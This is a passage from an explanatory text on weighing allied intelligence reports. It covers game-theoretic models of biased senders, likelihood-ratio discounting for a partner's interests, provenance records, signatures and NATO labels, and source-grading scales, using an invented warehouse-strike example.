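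The most alarming rating, "severe", is also the vaguest, since it covers everything from 0.47 to 1. "Low" is fairly precise, because a partner that wants more help has little reason to use it unless the threat is small. Software would therefore be wrong to treat a partner's highest threat rating as its most exact one.

At a bias of 1/4, the second range would have to be one unit wider than the first, which leaves no room for the first. At this bias or any higher one, the partner's messages give the receiver no information. The table below gives the receiver's typical error (the square root of the average squared error) when the partner uses as many messages as its bias allows.

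| Bias | Most messages that survive | Receiver's typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.06 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13 |
| 0.10 | 2, with a boundary at 0.30 | 0.18 |
| 0.20 | 2, with a boundary at 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 or more | 1, which conveys nothing | 0.29 |

The partner's bias also hurts the partner. If it could bind itself to tell the exact truth, its average loss at a bias of 0.05 would be 0.0025. With the three vague messages, its average loss is about 0.018, roughly seven times as much. A partner with a moderate bias therefore has its own reason to accept checks that would let the receiver believe it.

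A receiver can also bring about the worst outcome by itself. If it ignores everything a partner sends, the partner gains nothing by being honest, and the silence or noise that follows seems to justify ignoring the partner. This outcome is always possible in the model, even when the two sides have nearly identical interests. When their interests are exactly opposed, it is in effect the only possible outcome, as lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare explain.

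Crawford and Sobel's main theorem has held up, although Kono and Kandori (2021) had to repair its proof in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*. *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games* reports laboratory experiments that support the theory's central idea. People conveyed less as their interests diverged, and average payoffs were close to those predicted. But senders consistently revealed more of the truth than the theory predicts. Perhaps an ally would do the same, though intelligence officers have more practice at deception than most laboratory volunteers.

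### What silence is worth

A photograph of missile parts is harder to fake than a description such as "severe". A partner that can prove what it knows may have to choose between showing the evidence and keeping quiet. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each studied this situation in 1981, assuming that the sender can withhold information but can't lie.

Suppose the partner has counted the crates of missile parts in a warehouse, can prove its count, and wants the receiver to believe there are many. If ten is the highest possible count, a partner that counted ten will show its proof. Silence then implies nine or fewer, so a partner that counted nine will also show its proof, to avoid being mistaken for one that counted two. The same reasoning applies to eight, seven, and so on down to one. Only a partner that counted zero has no reason to show its proof, so the receiver should take silence to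 mean there are no crates.

The argument requires the receiver to know that the partner has the evidence. Suppose the receiver asks for this week's photographs of the inside of the warehouse and gets none. The partner certainly has some, but it holds back one set in five to protect whoever took them, even when they would help its case. Because this partner wants the strike, it is certain to stay silent if the building is empty but has only a 20% chance of staying silent if the parts are there. Silence therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.2, and the estimated probability that the parts are there falls from 10% to about 2%. If there is only an even chance that the partner has any photographs, the likelihood ratio is 0.6, and the estimate falls only to about 6%. The interest map therefore needs an entry for what each partner could withhold.

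Allies have many innocent reasons for silence, and originator control is a standing one. *Silence is Safest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) adds that silence is weaker evidence of bad news when the sender is unsure what its audience wants. A partner that can't tell whether a photograph will bring help or criticism may decide that sending nothing is safest.

People also tend to infer too little from silence. In laboratory experiments reported in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2015) found that receivers were not sceptical enough about information that senders withheld, so senders did not always disclose it. Software may do worse, because a photograph that never arrives creates no record for it to process. A system can take silence into account only if it logs each request to a partner, what the partner could have sent and whether the partner answered.

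### Partners who want different things

The value of asking a second partner depends on what that partner wants. *A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 2001) extends the cheap-talk model to two experts who speak in turn. Consulting the second expert never helps the receiver if both lean the same way, but always helps if they lean in opposite directions. In the latter case, the receiver may learn the whole truth if the experts can rebut each other. The experts in this model make no mistakes, but real partners do. A second partner with the same bias can therefore still correct errors from a poor camera, although it won't correct an exaggeration that both prefer.

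By this logic, Galmudug was the most useful source to ask before the strike near Galkayo. Its account would have been biased too, but in the opposite direction from Puntland's.

Battaglini (2002), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, showed that two biased experts can reveal everything when the decision has more than one part, even if their interests aren't opposed. Suppose the receiver must decide how heavily to strike and how soon. One partner always wants a heavier strike but has no preference of its own about timing, while another wants an earlier strike but doesn't care about its weight. The receiver can ask the first about timing and the second about weight, and neither has a reason to distort its answer.

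In Battaglini's 1999 draft, the biases don't have to match the questions so neatly, as long as the two biases don't lie along the same line. The receiver can then ask each expert a question that the expert's bias doesn't affect. This works even when the experts have extreme preferences. The result also holds when there is a small chance that an expert is mistaken, whereas Battaglini found that full revelation on a single scale generally doesn't.

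Such a division of labour won't arise by itself. Battaglini's draft describes the 1977 debate on the Clean Air Act in the US House of Representatives, when supporters of stricter rules gave evidence about health and almost ignored the economy, while opponents talked about little except jobs. The receiver has to ask each side about the other side's subject. This is difficult because partners usually know most about the matters in which they have most at stake, as with Estonia, which watches Russia closely because it fears Russia.

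The theory also assumes that the receiver knows which way each partner leans. *Robustness of full revelation in multisender cheap talk* (Meyer, Moreno de Barreda and Nafziger, 2019) covers the case where the receiver is unsure of the direction and size of both partners' biases and can choose only from a limited set of policies. Full revelation is still possible under some conditions, and wherever it is, it can be achieved with only small punishments for small deviations. This matters between allies, whose reports will often disagree slightly through honest error.

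Battaglini also notes in the draft that full honesty is much easier to obtain if the receiver can bind itself in advance, for example to a policy that hurts everyone whenever two experts disagree. A human receiver would usually abandon such a threat when the time came, since carrying it out would hurt them too. Software could apply the rule automatically, but partners would believe the threat only if they thought no commander would override it.

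### A long honest record

Allies exchange reports for years, and a partner that lies today may not be believed tomorrow. This makes most partners more honest than they would be in a single exchange, but *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) explains how it can also prepare the way for one large deception. In Sobel's models, one side doesn't know the other's motives and can learn about them only from the other's conduct. An unfriendly sender therefore has reason to provide accurate and valuable information for a time to build trust. At some point, the sender may gain more by deceiving the other side to "cash in on his reputation".

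As a rough calculation, suppose a partner expects ten more exchanges, each worth 1 unit to it if the receiver believes its reports. If a lie has a 60% chance of discovery, and discovery would end all ten exchanges, the partner's expected loss from lying is 6 units. It will tell the truth when a lie would gain it 2 units, but lie when it would gain 50. A partner whose government is about to fall, or whose alliance is about to end, has fewer future exchanges to lose and may lie for much less.

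A record of accurate reports on small matters is weak evidence that a partner will be honest about a large one. Suppose the receiver thinks there is a 30% chance that a partner would use a good record to mislead it on a large matter. If such a partner behaves exactly like an honest one on routine reports, twenty accurate reports leave the figure at 30%. If one in twenty of its routine reports is inaccurate, twenty accurate reports lower the figure only to about 13%.

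*An Experiment on Deception, Reputation and Trust* (Ettinger and Jehiel, 2016) paired receivers with senders for twenty rounds, one of which counted for more than the others. Some senders were machines that always told the truth, and others were people who wanted the receiver to decide wrongly. After each round the receiver learned whether the sender had lied. The hostile senders told the truth until the important round and then lied in it much more often than the standard theory predicts. An allied source's track record is therefore more informative if it also shows what the source stood to gain each time.

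### Where real allies differ from the models

Real allies depart from the assumptions of these models in several ways, some of which make a partner easier to believe. Cheap-talk models assume that a liar faces no penalty, and disclosure models assume that lying is impossible. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats these as two extremes, with most real communication in between. An ally that lies risks losing weapons, intelligence and goodwill, so it will often exaggerate less than it would like to.

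Other differences make the receiver's task harder. The models usually assume that the sender knows the truth, but the BND didn't know whether Curveball was lying. Dover argues that relying on a partner's vetting doubled the risk, and studying Germany's interests in Iraq would not have revealed that the vetting was poor. Crawford and Sobel's receiver knows the exact size of the sender's bias, while a real receiver can usually judge its direction but has to guess its size.

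The models also assume that the receiver wants only the truth. In 2002 many American officials wanted evidence of Iraqi weapons, and a partner eager to please an important ally may supply what that ally seems to want, as Egypt may have done with al-Libi. The partner then takes on the receiver's bias, so an interest map should include the receiver's interests too.

### The warehouse again

Software can use an interest map only if someone turns its entries into numbers. An honest partner's yes about the warehouse raised the estimate from 10% to 47%. That partner says yes 80% of the time when the true answer is yes and 10% of the time when it is no. Suppose there is also a 30% chance that the partner would say yes whatever it had seen, because it wants the building destroyed. In the other 70% of cases it reports honestly, with the same error rates.

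Of 1,000 such warehouses, 100 hold parts, and the partner says yes to 30 of these out of interest and to 80% of the remaining 70, which makes 86. Of the 900 without parts it says yes to 270 out of interest and to 10% of the remaining 630, which makes 333. Only 86 of the 419 yeses are right, or about 21%. With *q* for the chance that the partner would say yes regardless, the likelihood ratio is:

(*q* + 0.8(1 − *q*)) / (*q* + 0.1(1 − *q*)) = 0.86 / 0.37 ≈ 2.3

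| Chance of "yes" regardless (*q*) | Likelihood ratio | Estimate after a "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8 | 47% |
| 5% | 5.6 | 38% |
| 10% | 4.3 | 32% |
| 20% | 3 | 25% |
| 30% | 2.3 | 21% |
| 50% | 1.6 | 15% |
| 100% | 1 | 10% |

The first few percentage points of suspicion cause most of the drop in the estimate. A 10% suspicion lowers it by 15 points, while going from 30% to 50% lowers it by only about 5 more. Small doubts about a trusted partner therefore deserve more attention than fine distinctions between partners the receiver already distrusts.

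Better access doesn't make up for a partner's willingness to say yes regardless of the evidence. Even if its cameras never made a mistake, a 30% chance of an automatic yes would limit the likelihood ratio to 1 divided by 0.3, or 3.3, and the estimate to 27%.

This partner says no only when it is reporting honestly, so a "no" keeps its likelihood ratio of 0.22 and lowers the estimate to 2.4%, as before. Similarly, a "yes" from a partner that wants the warehouse spared would keep its ratio of 8. These reports go against the partner's interest and are the most credible it can make. A system that lowers a single reliability score for everything a partner sends would discard them.

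A receiver can begin by asking several people who know the partner to estimate *q* before they see the report. If half say 10% and half say 50%, the receiver can use the average, 30%. Averaging is exact for a single report because the partner's rates of true and false yeses both rise linearly with *q*.

The receiver can also estimate *q* from the partner's answers, even without ever learning what the buildings held. An honest partner would say yes to about 17% of warehouses like these, as it did to 170 out of 1,000 in the original example. Interest raises this rate to 0.17 + 0.83*q*. If the receiver picks 50 similar warehouses, asks about each, and gets 21 yeses (42%), then *q* is about 30%. But with only 50 answers, *q* could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 47%, which puts the final estimate anywhere from 29% down to 16%.

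The receiver has to choose the warehouses itself, because a partner that volunteers reports may mention only suspicious buildings, and a high rate of yeses would then not indicate bias. The method also relies on the 10% starting estimate. If 20% of the warehouses really held parts, an honest partner would say yes to 24% of them, and the same 21 yeses would put *q* at about 24%. By Sobel's argument, a partner may also answer 50 routine questions honestly and lie about the one building it badly wants destroyed. When the stakes are much higher than in the sample, the receiver is safer treating the measured *q* as a minimum and auditing the claim itself.

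## Recording where each report came from

A receiver can measure how often a partner would say yes regardless of the truth only if it still knows, months later, which answers came from that partner. It also needs records to discount a report for its supplier's interests and to weigh a partner's silence.

Provenance is the record of where an item came from and what people and machines did to it on the way. The receiver should start the record when the item arrives, while the liaison officer who received it still remembers the details and can ask the partner about any gaps.

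### What to write down

The supplier and the original source need separate entries, so that analysts don't trust an informant just because they trust the service that passes on his story. The record also needs both the date the information was collected and the date the report arrived, because even a newly arrived report may be out of date, as the intelligence on the Minab school reportedly was. Every translation, summary or rewrite needs its own entry too, since an analyst reading Curveball's twice-translated reports could hardly tell which phrases were his.

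The table is a complete record for the warehouse report, with invented details.

| Entry | Warehouse report |
|---|---|
| Identifier | R-0412 |
| Supplier | Partner A's military intelligence service, through its liaison office |
| Original source | A-17, a pseudonym the partner has used since January; six earlier reports |
| How the source knows | Saw crates go in; heard from a dock worker that they held missile parts (partner's answer to a question on 8 May; absent from the report) |
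| Means of collection | Interview by a partner officer; four photographs from the informant's phone |
| Date of observation | 3 May |
| Date of reporting | Partner's summary 6 May; arrival 7 May |
| Handling | Partner's desk cut nine pages of interview notes to one and translated it; receiver's language model (version on file) extracted "missile parts at warehouse"; no analyst has compared the extract with the summary |
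| Removed | Informant's name and job; the interview notes; location data from the photographs |
| Doubts | Asked on 8 May whether A-17 had ever given false information; no answer by 10 May |
| Other requests | Asked for all the photographs; partner replied that it could release only four |
| Partner's interest | Wants a strike whatever the building holds (restricted link to the interest map) |
| Release rule | Originator control: no onward sharing, no contact with the source |
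| Integrity | Hash of the file as it arrived; partner's signature valid |

The most useful thing to record is how the source knows. The partner's summary said that missile parts had arrived, but when the receiver asked, it learned that the informant, a dock worker, had seen only crates. The partner may have left out the dock worker to save space, without meaning to exaggerate.

If the software stores an empty field both when the partner has no doubts and when nobody asked, it will treat an unexamined report as a clean one. The form should offer "none", "unknown", "refused" and "not asked" as separate answers.

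Nobody can fill in such a form for every radar reading, so a sensor feed can have one standing record covering the sensor, its operator and the processing software, with a timestamp on each reading. The partner then has to tell the receiver whenever it changes the software or the alert threshold, because either change could alter the feed's false alarm rate.

### Following a report through the software

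A person can read the table, but software that tracks thousands of reports through translation and fusion needs a format that other systems can also process. PROV, a general standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), was designed for this kind of exchange. W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013) describes history in terms of entities, activities and agents. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a document or a photograph. An activity takes place over time and uses or produces entities. An agent is a person, organisation or program that bears some responsibility for what happened. The *PROV Model Primer* (2013) gives the example of translation, an activity that turns one version of a document into another.

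In PROV's notation, the main steps of the warehouse report look like this:

```
wasAttributedTo(a:notes, a:A-17)
used(a:summarise, a:notes, -)
wasGeneratedBy(a:summary, a:summarise, -)
wasAssociatedWith(a:summarise, a:desk, -)
actedOnBehalfOf(a:desk, a:service)
wasDerivedFrom(a:summary, a:notes)
used(r:extract, a:summary, -)
wasGeneratedBy(r:claim, r:extract, -)
wasAssociatedWith(r:extract, r:model, -)
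wasDerivedFrom(r:claim, a:summary)
```

The partner created the identifiers that begin with "a:", and the receiver created those that begin with "r:". A lone hyphen marks an optional detail, such as the time, that the author left out. The partner's desk generated the summary from the interview notes, and the receiver's language model generated the claim from the summary. The notes stay in the partner's files. In its worked example, W3C cites some restricted-access documents by their identifiers alone, and a partner can do the same for an informant.

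These links let a receiver who withdraws a bad report find everything derived from it. If the partner admits that A-17 lied, the software can start from his pseudonym and follow the derivation links forward to the summary, the claim, the symbol on the map and every target list that included it. In 2002, after the DIA issued its fabrication notice on the INC major's report, such a search could have shown that the draft of the October estimate used the report, if the drafters had recorded their sources.

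Deciding what counts as a derivation is difficult. An artist may mix paint that never reaches the canvas, and W3C would not normally treat the painting as derived from the unused paint, but it leaves the test to whoever writes the record. When a language model reads fifty reports and writes one paragraph, nobody can easily tell which reports influenced the wording. A cautious system logs all fifty as used, which the software can observe, and records a derivation only when a person or a separate check has confirmed it. Withdrawing a report then triggers an urgent review of the confirmed derivations and a slower review of everything else that used the report. If the system recorded a derivation from every report used, each withdrawal would flag so much material that analysts would soon ignore the flags.

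The partner also writes part of this history, and may have reasons to distort it. PROV handles this with bundles, which are named sets of provenance statements with a recorded author. The partner's account of its interview and summary goes into one bundle and the receiver's account of its own processing into another, so that a reader can trust them to different degrees. Software can also check a history for contradictions. *Constraints of the PROV Data Model* (De Nies, 2013) describes the purpose of validation as ensuring a consistent history of objects and their interactions. Validation would reject a summary that used interview notes before they existed, but it would not detect an invented informant and interview if the partner made the dates consistent.

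### Signatures and hashes

A PROV record is ordinary text, so a receiver also needs to know whether anyone has altered it. A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. Changing one comma in the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody has a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. The receiver stores the hash when the record arrives, then can recompute it later and compare the two to check whether the file has changed.

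A hash alone doesn't show who made the file, so the partner signs the hash with a private key that only it holds, and the receiver checks the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that someone with the partner's private key signed exactly this file. It is not evidence that the contents are true, that the partner sent everything it had, or that the text accurately reports what the informant said. If the BND had signed all of Curveball's reports, the signatures would have been valid despite the false claims in them.

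Signing still gives a partner some reason not to lie, because the partner can't easily disown a signed report. In the terms of the interest map, this raises the chance that somebody will trace a lie to the partner. Signing doesn't record doubts that a partner shares only in conversation, as the BND's representative did over lunch. The receiver can at least write down such a remark, sign the note and attach it to the reports the same day.

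A translation is a new file with a new hash, so the partner's signature covers only the text that the partner sent. Each later step needs its own signature and a reference to the hash of the version before it. The US National Security Agency recommends much the same in *AI Data Security* (2025), written with the FBI, the American cybersecurity agency CISA, and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and Britain. The guidance advises organisations to sign original data and to have anyone who revises the data sign the revision. It also advises them to log the data's path through an AI system in a signed ledger, where users can add entries but not change old ones. A common way to build such a ledger is to include the hash of each entry in the next, so that a changed entry no longer matches what follows. The ledger also protects the partner, since the receiver's staff can't quietly rewrite a report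 after a bad strike.

Much of the guidance concerns tampering by outsiders and careless handling of data, and some of its advice gives weak protection against a partner with reasons to mislead. It recommends using authoritative sources as far as possible, and an allied intelligence service would normally count as one. For material collected from the web, it suggests trusting an item only when it appears on many sites. Applied to allied reports, that rule would make a partner's single report seem more trustworthy if it came back through several channels.

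NSA also advises users of outside data to consider requiring suppliers to formally certify that their datasets and models are free from known compromised data, and this advice applies better here. A partner that believes its informant can sign such a certificate in good faith even if the informant is lying, so a certificate adds little, but a refusal can be very informative. A system with an entry for certification could have shown the BND's refusal beside each of Curveball's reports.

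### Photographs with credentials

The informant's four photographs can carry a signed record of their origin and edits. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, maintains a standard for attaching such records to images and other media. Its *Content Credentials* (2026) presents version 2.3, from January. The camera or editing program gathers assertions about the file, such as when it was made and how it was edited, and combines them with a claim and a signature in a manifest. A "hard binding" ties the manifest to the image data, so the two no longer match if the picture is changed afterwards. With a trusted time-stamp, a receiver can check years later that the signing credentials were valid when the manifest was signed.

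C2PA bases trust on the signer's identity, and for many images the signer is a company. Creator Assertions' *Identity Assertion* (2024), a draft extension to the standard, explains that the signature comes from the vendor whose software or hardware produced the claim. A valid credential on a warehouse photograph might therefore show which maker's phone took it, but not who held the phone. The extension lets a person or organisation add proof of a digital identity, which an informant in danger would refuse to do.

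The C2PA standard allows an "update manifest" to add or redact an assertion without changing the image, so a partner could remove the record of where its informant stood and leave the rest checkable.

None of this protects against a staged scene. The NSA warns that such metadata alone can't show whether content is true. Credentials also can't show which photographs the partner left out. The phone's file numbers may help identify gaps, if the partner leaves them in. Files numbered 212, 219, 240 and 251 would suggest that the phone took other pictures in between, and the receiver could ask what they show.

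### NATO labels

NATO standardization agreements (STANAGs) include standards for attaching information to data. STANAG 4774 sets the format of confidentiality labels, STANAG 4778 specifies how to bind labels and other metadata to a file, and STANAG 5636 defines common descriptive attributes that help users find data. The summary of NATO's *Metadata Binding Mechanism* (2017) calls consistent binding a necessary step towards trust between partners who share information.

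Isode (2026), which sells military messaging software, shows a sample label from a NATO interoperability exercise held in June 2025. The label lists the policy it follows, a classification of SECRET, permission to release to Australia, its creation date and a review date in 2034. Software compares these entries with a reader's clearance to determine whether the reader may open the item. The label has no entry for how the information was obtained or how reliable it is, so a system can enforce the label correctly and still show a cleared officer a fabricated report.

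STANAG 4778 could record more about provenance, because it can bind other metadata as well as labels and can attach different labels to different parts of a document. A partner could mark its main claim for wide release and restrict the paragraph that explains its doubts. The receiver's analysts would see the doubts, and the software could show everyone else that a restricted paragraph exists. In principle, the same mechanism could carry the whole intake record.

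NATO's format for binding labels to data gives more or less protection depending on the options the sender chooses. According to IANA (2023), the registry of internet formats, the format's digital signature is optional, and a file may contain links to the data instead of the data. Someone with access to an unsigned file could change the label unnoticed, and a program that copies linked data can leave the label behind.

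Each network usually has its own labelling policy, so a report's label may need converting when it moves from one network to another. Isode sells software that does this. A signature that covered the old label will fail on the new one, so the gateway has to sign again, and the receiver then relies on the gateway. The partner's original package should be kept next to the converted copy.

### Where the record breaks

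Originator control leaves a gap at the start of the record, and release rules can interrupt it later. *Information Sharing for Allied Air and Space Operations* (2025), from NATO's Joint Analysis and Lessons Learned Centre, lists among the obstacles nations' reluctance to share sensitive information, which it classes as "national caveats", along with overly restrictive classification rules and large volumes of unstructured data that hinder automation. In intelligence work, "caveat" also means a warning about a report's weaknesses. An engineer who stores both kinds of caveat in one field will confuse limits on who may read a report with warnings about how far to believe it.

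Warnings about a report's weaknesses tend to disappear as people shorten the text, as one about al-Libi did in the CIA's paper of June 2002. Each cut can look harmless. But if five people or programs handle a report in turn, and each has a 90% chance of keeping a caveat, the caveat has only about a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of surviving all five. The rates are invented, but the example shows why a system shouldn't depend on careful editing to preserve caveats.

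The safer design stores each caveat as a separate item linked to the claim, and every product that uses the claim inherits the caveat. In the 2025 guidance, NSA applies a similar rule to secrecy, advising that an AI system's output should generally have the same classification as its input. If caveats were inherited the same way, a summary of the warehouse report would carry "contents known only from a dock worker" until a named person removed it and gave a reason. Inherited caveats accumulate, so the display has to show those relevant to the decision first.

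Fusion software can lose all of this in a single step. A program that turns a report into a map symbol needs a place, a time and a type of object, and it drops anything its database has no column for. An operator can check whether the origin is kept by picking fifty symbols at random and trying to trace each to its original reports. Even if all fifty can be traced, the true failure rate could be as high as about 6%, so the test is worth repeating after each software update.

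### Protecting the informant without losing track of him

A receiver must be able to identify which reports came from the same informant. A stable pseudonym is enough for this, so the receiver seldom needs the informant's name. American analysts knew one informant as "Curveball", and that pseudonym would have let software count all his reports as one man's account.

The pseudonym should be a random code from a list that the partner keeps to itself. A plain hash of the informant's name is unsafe, because the receiver could hash the names of everyone who works at the warehouse and look for a match. Twenty reports under one code may still show where the informant was on twenty dates, and few people will have been in all those places. The partner may reasonably insist on changing the code from time to time, but it should tell the receiver when it does, or the receiver will mistake an existing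 informant for a new one.

The codes two partners give their informants won't match even if both are paying the same man. The receiver could ask one partner about the other's informant, but that might reveal the other's report and break its originator control. To let the receiver check whether two reports share a source, the partners can agree on a secret key and each use it to turn their informant's name and date of birth into a new code. The receiver doesn't have the key, so it learns only whether the new codes match. A match is much stronger evidence than a mismatch, because different spellings of an Arabic name or a false date of birth would produce different codes. The codes also won't match if two informants heard the story from the same dock worker.

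The method depends on both partners running it honestly. A partner that wants a strike could give one man two codes so that his story appears to come from two people, and the codes would not reveal this. The receiver can ask the partner to sign a statement that each code stands for a different person, and record the answer or refusal with the report.

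## Grading the source and the report

Once a receiver can tell one informant's reports from another's, it can start to judge both the informants and their reports. Most Western armed forces use a letter for source reliability, based on the source's access and past record, and a number for information credibility, based on the report's content and its agreement with other evidence. British naval intelligence devised this scheme during the Second World War, which is why it is called the Admiralty system, and NATO still uses it. *A Dynamic Logic for Information Evaluation in Intelligence* (Icard, 2024) gives the descriptions of the grades, which the table paraphrases.

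| Letter | Source reliability | Number | Information credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable: no doubts, and a record of complete reliability | 1 | Confirmed: independent sources support it, and it fits other information |
| B | Usually reliable: minor doubts, and mostly valid information so far | 2 | Probably true: unconfirmed, but fits other information on the subject |
| C | Fairly reliable: some doubt, but has given valid information before | 3 | Possibly true: unconfirmed, and agrees with some other information |
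| D | Not usually reliable: significant doubt, but has given valid information before | 4 | Doubtfully true: unconfirmed but possible, with no other information on the subject |
| E | Unreliable: lacks authenticity, trustworthiness and competence, with a record of invalid information | 5 | Improbable: unconfirmed, and other information contradicts it |
| F | Cannot be judged: no basis for a grade | 6 | Cannot be judged: no basis for a grade |

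The grades F and 6 mean "unknown", not "worst". Software that converts the letter grades to the numbers 1 to 6 and sorts by them will rank a new informant (F) below a proven liar (E).

NATO doctrine tells officers to grade the source and the report independently, since a good source can pass on an absurd story and a bad one can be right. This is hard with the warehouse report because it has two sources, the partner's service and the informant A-17, but the system has room for only one source letter. Suppose the service has earned a B. The receiver has checked none of A-17's six earlier reports, and the partner hasn't answered whether he ever gave false information, so A-17 gets an F. By contrast, in 2002 the Defense Intelligence Agency called the Iraqi National Congress's major reliable, although he was a new source.

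The report also makes two claims. The first, that A-17 saw crates go in, fits what a working warehouse does and might get a 2. His photographs can't raise it to a 1, because they also come from him. The second, that the crates held missile parts, rests only on a dock worker's word, so it gets a 4. Careful grading gives F2 for the crates and F4 for their contents, but an officer in a hurry who has only the partner's one-page summary could easily grade the whole report B2.

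Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) quote an older NATO text under which information with no basis for comparison gets a 6. Two careful officers could therefore grade the same evidence differently, one writing "doubtfully true" and the other "cannot be judged". Allies with unique access send many reports that can't be compared with anything else.

### Police grades and American source descriptions

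British police grade how a source knows the information it reports, which the Admiralty system does not. The College of Policing's *Completing an intelligence report* sets out the 3×5×2 scheme, which followed the College's older 5×5×5.

- Source: 1 is reliable, meaning competent and generally right in the past; 2 is untested; 3 is not reliable.
- Information: A means the source knows it directly; B means indirectly, but separate first-hand intelligence corroborates it; C means indirectly; D means nobody can assess it, as with an anonymous tip; E means the officer suspects it is false.
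- Handling: P permits lawful sharing, and C permits it with conditions.

Under this scheme the crates are 2A and the missile parts 2C, so the grade marks the parts as hearsay. But NATO armies use A for a trusted source, whereas British police forces use it for an eyewitness, who may be lying. Software that takes feeds from both has to store the name of the scheme with every grade.

American rules rely more on prose. Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets standards for analysis across the American agencies, lists a source's access, motivation and possible bias among the factors that analysts should describe. Directive 206 governs how finished products cite and describe their sources. An analyst following Directive 203 might write of the warehouse: "An informant of an allied service saw crates arrive but learned of their contents from someone else. We have not checked his earlier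 reports, and the service wants this building destroyed." A commander would learn more from those two sentences than from "B2", but a program that ranks targets can do little with them until somebody turns them into data.

These directives govern finished analysis, so nobody has to apply them to a raw report that goes straight into a targeting system. Van Gelder (2019), in *The ODNI rating scale issues abound*, describes how reviewers score products against Directive 203. Two raters agree on a score and explain it in comments, then a third checks the quality of their work. *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, an experimental study of whether the directive suits this kind of review, also covers only finished products. Few organisations could spare three people to review each item in a partner feed.

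### What officers do with the grades

In a US Army field exercise in the 1960s, fewer than half of the reports had grades. Of the 695 pairs of grades that officers assigned, 75% were B2, and 87% were on the diagonal A1, B2, C3, D4, E5, F6. Officers never used 21 of the 36 possible combinations. Daniel Irwin and David Mandel, who published a critique of the system in 2019, call B2 an "accountability sweet spot" because it lets an officer present the information as valuable without looking gullible. They also object that the criteria are vague. "Usually" in "usually reliable" could mean six times in ten or nineteen in twenty. Software can't use a grade to distinguish between the three-quarters of graded reports that share it.

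A follow-up study compared the grades that officers on an intelligence course gave with their school's answers. The two differed about 15% of the time on reliability and 49% on credibility. A flow chart of simple questions, meant to lead officers to the right grade, did not improve their grading.

Samet (1975), in *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*, studied what the grades mean to the people who read them. He asked US Army captains near the end of an intelligence course to complete a set of tasks twice, two weeks apart. In one task each captain saw two reports, one warning of an attack on camp X and the other of an attack on camp Y, and chose the likelier from their grades alone. In another the captains gave the probability that a report with a given pair of grades was true. (Samet and the manuals of the time called the second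 grade "accuracy".)

On average the captains put A1 at 96%, B2 at 81% and C3 at 60%. Individual captains put both "possibly true" and "fairly reliable" anywhere from 40% to 80%. If a commander acts on anything above 60%, such a grade will lead to a strike or not depending on who reads it. The captains did agree closely on the order of the 25 combinations, with an average rank correlation of 0.89. So officers can use the grades to communicate a ranking fairly well, but not the probabilities. Of the 49 officers who attended both sessions, Samet excluded 12 for incoherent answers, so his figures may overstate how well real users interpret the grades.

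Only 10 of the 37 treated the two scales as independent, as their manual required. The rest expected a report from a B source to be rated 2 and one from a C source to be rated 3. Samet thought this reasonable, because an officer who knows nothing else about a report can judge it only by the source's record.

When the two grades conflicted, the credibility grade usually had more influence. An unreliable source with a confirmed report (E1) got 75%, and a completely reliable source with an improbable report (A5) got 38%. A drop of two letters in reliability had about the same effect as a drop of one number in credibility. An ally with a reason to mislead therefore gains more by making its claim look confirmed than by building a good record. The INC major, himself a poor source, made Curveball's claims look confirmed.

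Later work by Kelly and colleagues complicates this result. They showed pairs of grades to 74 Canadian and British intelligence analysts and to 175 members of the public. When asked how likely a report was to be accurate, the analysts rated E1 a little above A5, but in milder conflicts, such as A3 against C1, they weighted the source's grade and the report's grade about equally. When asked how trustworthy the information was, they favoured the better source in all three comparisons. The public gave much the same answers. The question on an analyst's screen should therefore be "How likely is this to be true?", since a question about trust will lead people to favour a respected ally's report even when its content is less credible.

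It is less clear whether conflicting grades also make people inconsistent. Mandel, Irwin and colleagues reported in 2023 that analysts who judged the same grades twice gave more consistent answers when the letter and number agreed. Kelly and colleagues, a team that includes Mandel, traced this result to the earlier paper's measure of error, which favoured answers near either end of the scale, such as those A1 and E5 produce. With a different measure, error was lowest for moderate conflicts such as A3, in both the new data and the old. The team considers the question open. Samet's captains were inconsistent in about a third of cases, making choices between the camps that did not match the probabilities they gave in the other task.

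### A field for interest

Neither the letter nor the number records whether the supplier gains from being believed. The Admiralty descriptions mention trustworthiness, but only as a general quality of the source. Police guidance lists motive as one possible reason to grade a source "not reliable", but that grade casts doubt on everything the source sends, including reports against its own interest. Officers explain the grade in a risk assessment that doesn't leave the intelligence unit, so another force sees the grade of 3 but not the reason for it.

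Icard describes a scheme that comes closer. It combines three kinds of content (true, indeterminate or false) with three kinds of source (honest, imprecise or dishonest) to give nine categories. A true statement from a deliberately imprecise source counts as an omission, which is roughly what a partner does when it sends four photographs out of fifty. But an officer would have to know what the source believes, and nobody knows that on the day a report arrives. The partner's interest is easier to establish than its beliefs.

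A separate interest field should cover the specific report as well as the partner. It needs only four values: the partner gains if the receiver believes the report, the partner loses, the partner has no stake, or nobody has assessed the partner's stake. If the partner gains, the field should also record *q*, the chance that the partner would have said the same thing whether or not it was true. The officer who grades the report should leave motive out of the letter grade, or the system will discount the report for motive twice.

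For the warehouse, the complete entry might look like this, with the invented rates used earlier for an honest partner.

| Field | Crates went in | Crates held missile parts |
|---|---|---|
| Partner's record on this subject | B | B |
| Informant A-17 | F | F |
| How he knows | Saw it | A dock worker told him |
| Credibility | 2 | 4 |
| Partner's interest | Gains if believed | Gains if believed |
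| Chance of the same report regardless (*q*) | Not needed: nobody disputes the crates | 30%, with estimates from 10% to 50% |
| Likelihood ratio | Not needed | 2.3, or between 1.6 and 4.3 |

The likelihood ratio of 2.3 gives a 21% chance that the parts are there, before any further discount for hearsay. The hurried officer wrote B2, a grade the captains read, on average, as 81%.

The experiments so far covered only the letter and the number, so we don't yet know whether officers would grade a third field, interest, separately. Most of Samet's captains couldn't grade even two fields separately. Software can help by hiding the interest field until the officer has entered the other grades.

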